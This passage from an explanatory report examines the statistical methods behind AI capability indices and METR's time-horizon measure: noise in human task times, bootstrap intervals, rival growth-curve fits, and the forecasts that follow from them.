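Two reference models fix the scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 by definition and GPT-5 scores 150. Every other model's index value is then

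$$130 + 20\,\frac{\theta_m - \theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}{\theta_{\text{GPT-5}} - \theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

Errors in the estimated abilities of the two reference models carry over into the other models' scores. If the estimated gap between the reference models were 10% too small, a model that should score 160 would score 163.

One way to get an interval for an index value is to resample the benchmarks with replacement, refit all the abilities and difficulties, rescale to the two reference models, and repeat many times. The spread of the results shows how much the value depends on which benchmarks are in the collection, but it leaves out errors common to all of them. The reference models are fixed at 130 and 150 in every round, so their intervals have zero width, and the other models' intervals describe only their positions relative to those two.

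*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated ability rose linearly over time, although the method uses no dates. Epoch AI later replaced the single line with two to fit a speed-up in April 2024. Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

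A high index value does not guarantee good performance outside the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) expresses a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

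The current version uses about 230 tasks from about 80 families, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. Each AI model tries each task several times. METR then fits a separate curve for each AI model:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta(\ln h - \ln t).$$

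Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The human time takes the place of difficulty, so METR needs no reference models to fix the scale. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

$$h_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

In March 2026, METR's time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.59, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only 1.5.

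The first of two regressions fits a curve for one AI model across tasks, with log human time as the predictor. The second fits a line across AI models to estimate the trend in progress, with release date as the predictor and log horizon as the response. Human times are very noisy, whereas release dates have almost no noise.

### Noise in the human times

Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, measured this noise using tasks that several people had completed, and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no one had completed a task, METR used an estimate by a researcher or expert, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

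On a log scale this is classical error, and it flattens the success curve. If log lengths average $\mu$ and have a reliability ratio of $\rho$, the fitted curve crosses 50% at

$$\ln h_{\text{fitted}} = \mu + \frac{\ln h - \mu}{\rho}.$$

The 50% horizon therefore does not change for an AI model whose horizon equals the average task length, and it moves away from the average for every other model. The 80% horizon moves both because of this stretching and because mixing tasks of different true lengths causes further flattening.

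The table shows both effects for tasks with an average length of 30 minutes, a reliability ratio of 0.9 and a true $\beta$ of 0.77. It assumes normally distributed log lengths, with a measured SD of 2.

| True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 30 min | 5.0 min | 3.7 min |
| 2 h | 2 h 20 min | 20 min | 17 min |
| 8 h | 10 h 53 min | 79 min | 81 min |

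For an AI model of middling ability, noise doesn't change the 50% horizon but shortens the 80% horizon by a quarter. For a model whose ability is far above the average task difficulty, the pattern reverses, because its 80% horizon is near the middle of the difficulty range and its 50% horizon is at the upper end.

Barry's results follow this pattern. Correcting the human times with SIMEX, which works by adding more noise, hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 but consistently raised their 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by only 9%.

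These corrections are rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true correction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which capped recorded times at eight hours, reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

Whether to correct the curve depends on its use. The uncorrected curve gives the right chance of success on a new task from the same pool if people timed it in the same way, just as a flattened OLS line gives the right prediction for a target measured with the same noise. But the uncorrected curve gives the wrong chance of success for a company that knows precisely how long its own jobs take.

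Noise in the human times can also make progress look faster. The formula stretches all log horizons by $1/\rho$, so if $\rho$ is 0.9, a true doubling time of 4.8 months would appear as 4.3. The real effect seems smaller. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error in the same direction for every task, as large as the typical difference between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

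A constant factor like that shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. The times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in them could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. If the long tasks take half as long as recorded, the newest models' time horizons could be overstated by up to one doubling. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data.

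### What METR's intervals cover

METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap. It samples task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve to each resample.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

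The first row comes from METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) and the second from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The third comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* and is the last point METR added to the plot for this set of tasks, in May 2026.

Mythos Preview's interval is not the product of a better measurement, although it is narrower than the others in relative terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limits of 55 and 66 hours come entirely from extrapolating the curve.

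Very few tasks support the upper end of the plot. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the length range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Barry similarly found that leaving out the 34 tasks with public solutions reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

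Resampling tasks captures this dependence on a few of them, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty. But every bootstrap round reuses the same recorded human times, and therefore contains the same flattening, and assumes the same logistic shape. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve and raises the 50% horizon. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

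The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's curve to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared it with exponential decay. The two curves gave very similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

Barry also tested each curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best. Each AI model has too few informative tasks to estimate its own slope well, so it helps to use data from the other models. A hierarchical model would do this automatically.

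To estimate the trend over time, an analyst can resample the AI models as well as the tasks, which shows how much the slope depends on particular releases. However, successive models from one developer are not independent, and resampling past models cannot reveal a future change in the trend.

### Tasks of the same length but different difficulty

METR's curve assigns the same chance of success to every task of a given length, but two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI model. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for this with a Bayesian item response model. In simplified form, its upper layers are

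$$d_i = c + k\ln t_i + \delta_i, \qquad \theta_m = g(\text{release date}_m) + \eta_m.$$

The term $\delta_i$ is the part of a task's difficulty that its length does not explain, and $\eta_m$ is an AI model's distance from the trend $g$. Both resemble residual scatter in an emergent constraint.

This separates two kinds of 80% horizon, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a task drawn at random. The first is longer, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The two horizons are the same at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for an average task but only 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

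METR researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task version. A logistic fit pools all attempts on all tasks of about the same length, so its gentle slope already includes the differences in difficulty. A calculation supports them. If an AI model has a 50% horizon of five hours, success on a single task follows a curve with a $\beta$ of 1.5, and differences in difficulty are equivalent to an SD of 2 in log length, then the 80% horizon is about two hours for an average task and 42 minutes for a random one. A logistic curve fitted to the pooled attempts would give a result close to 42 minutes. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the average-task version, but did not withdraw the much shorter estimates.

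Those estimates are probably too short for another reason. A statistician working with METR suggested that Moss's model counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The statistician's own Bayesian model treated tasks with measured human times separately from the rest, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's rather than a tenth of them. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Moss agrees that a better answer requires modelling the human times, and expects that with the public data the result would depend heavily on the prior.

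### A flat stretch in the time scale

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether task difficulty rises linearly with log human time. They fitted an item response model to 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could only rise.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task was barely harder for AI models than a 3-minute one. Models therefore had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

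Their model predicted withheld task families better than the straight-line version on all their 12 measures. The improvement came mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, because bootstrapping does not correct for fitting the wrong curve. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

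Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimated abilities, after rescaling, matched METR's published log horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's plot may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks horizons in the strict sense. This is reassuring for the trend but makes the units harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the line could have another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours.

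They also found that repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same task usually give the same result. All attempts agreed in 83% of cases, compared with an expected 60% if attempts were independent. For example, METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third averaged a 50% success rate, six attempts at a task would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

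### Different growth curves on the same data

Moss fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability means horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic curve makes them grow faster than exponentially, a power law allows either faster or slower growth, and an S-curve levels off.

All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points on a log-probability scale, too little for Moss to prefer one.

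| Growth of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The S-curve almost never reached either horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. For the 125-year horizon, the quadratic curve gives a central date 31 months earlier than the linear curve does, a gap wider than the whole linear interval. An analyst has to add an allowance for this uncertainty by judgement, as with discrepancy in climate work.

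With linear growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Over two years, that interval alone implies growth of between 26-fold and 90-fold. Moss notes that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact.

The dates also depend on the definition of an 80% horizon. Moss says the difference is no more than about a year, but in Moss's linear results the one-month horizon at 80% arrives in February 2029 for an average task and in October 2030 for a random one. This 20-month delay matches what a 26-fold gap between the two definitions should produce at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

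METR researchers noted that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected the more extreme curves to fit that longer record badly. Moss refitted all four curves with the older models included and still could not distinguish between them. When METR compared fits on models from 2019 to March 2025, it found that exponential growth in horizons fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. The two findings are compatible because linear growth in hours fits the past far worse than any of Moss's curves.

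### METR's view of its own precision

Kwa, a main author on the original paper, agrees with many of the criticisms. He wrote in January 2026 that he did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. But he defends the trend. The horizons span several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error in any one of them hardly changes the slope. Comparisons between AI models are also somewhat more precise than single horizons, because the models attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard set lowers all their horizons.

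It is harder to determine which tasks the trend applies to. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. shash42 objects that developers train their models on the same kinds of cybersecurity and machine learning problems that METR uses. Kwa partly agrees, noting that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate performance on real work.

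METR responded with a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A line fitted to automatically graded tasks may therefore give the wrong prediction for open-ended research, however precisely METR estimates the line.

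### Retesting AI models and checking forecasts

Repeated timings by different people measure the noise in task length as a predictor, just as repeated climate model runs measure the noise in $\Psi$. Leaving out whole task families is a better test than leaving out single tasks, for the same reason that climate scientists leave out whole modelling centres.

AI forecasters can collect new results quickly, whereas climate scientists cannot rerun the Earth. METR plans six attempts per task, about 1,000 in all. In theory these take a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. However, attempts at the same task mostly agree, so more of them would narrow METR's intervals very little. More long tasks and people to time them would help, but Kwa describes both as very expensive.

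Forecasters can also learn within months that they were wrong. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too low. In May METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The estimate's 95% interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, contains Cotra's entire 15-to-40-hour range, so it is too imprecise to score the forecast.
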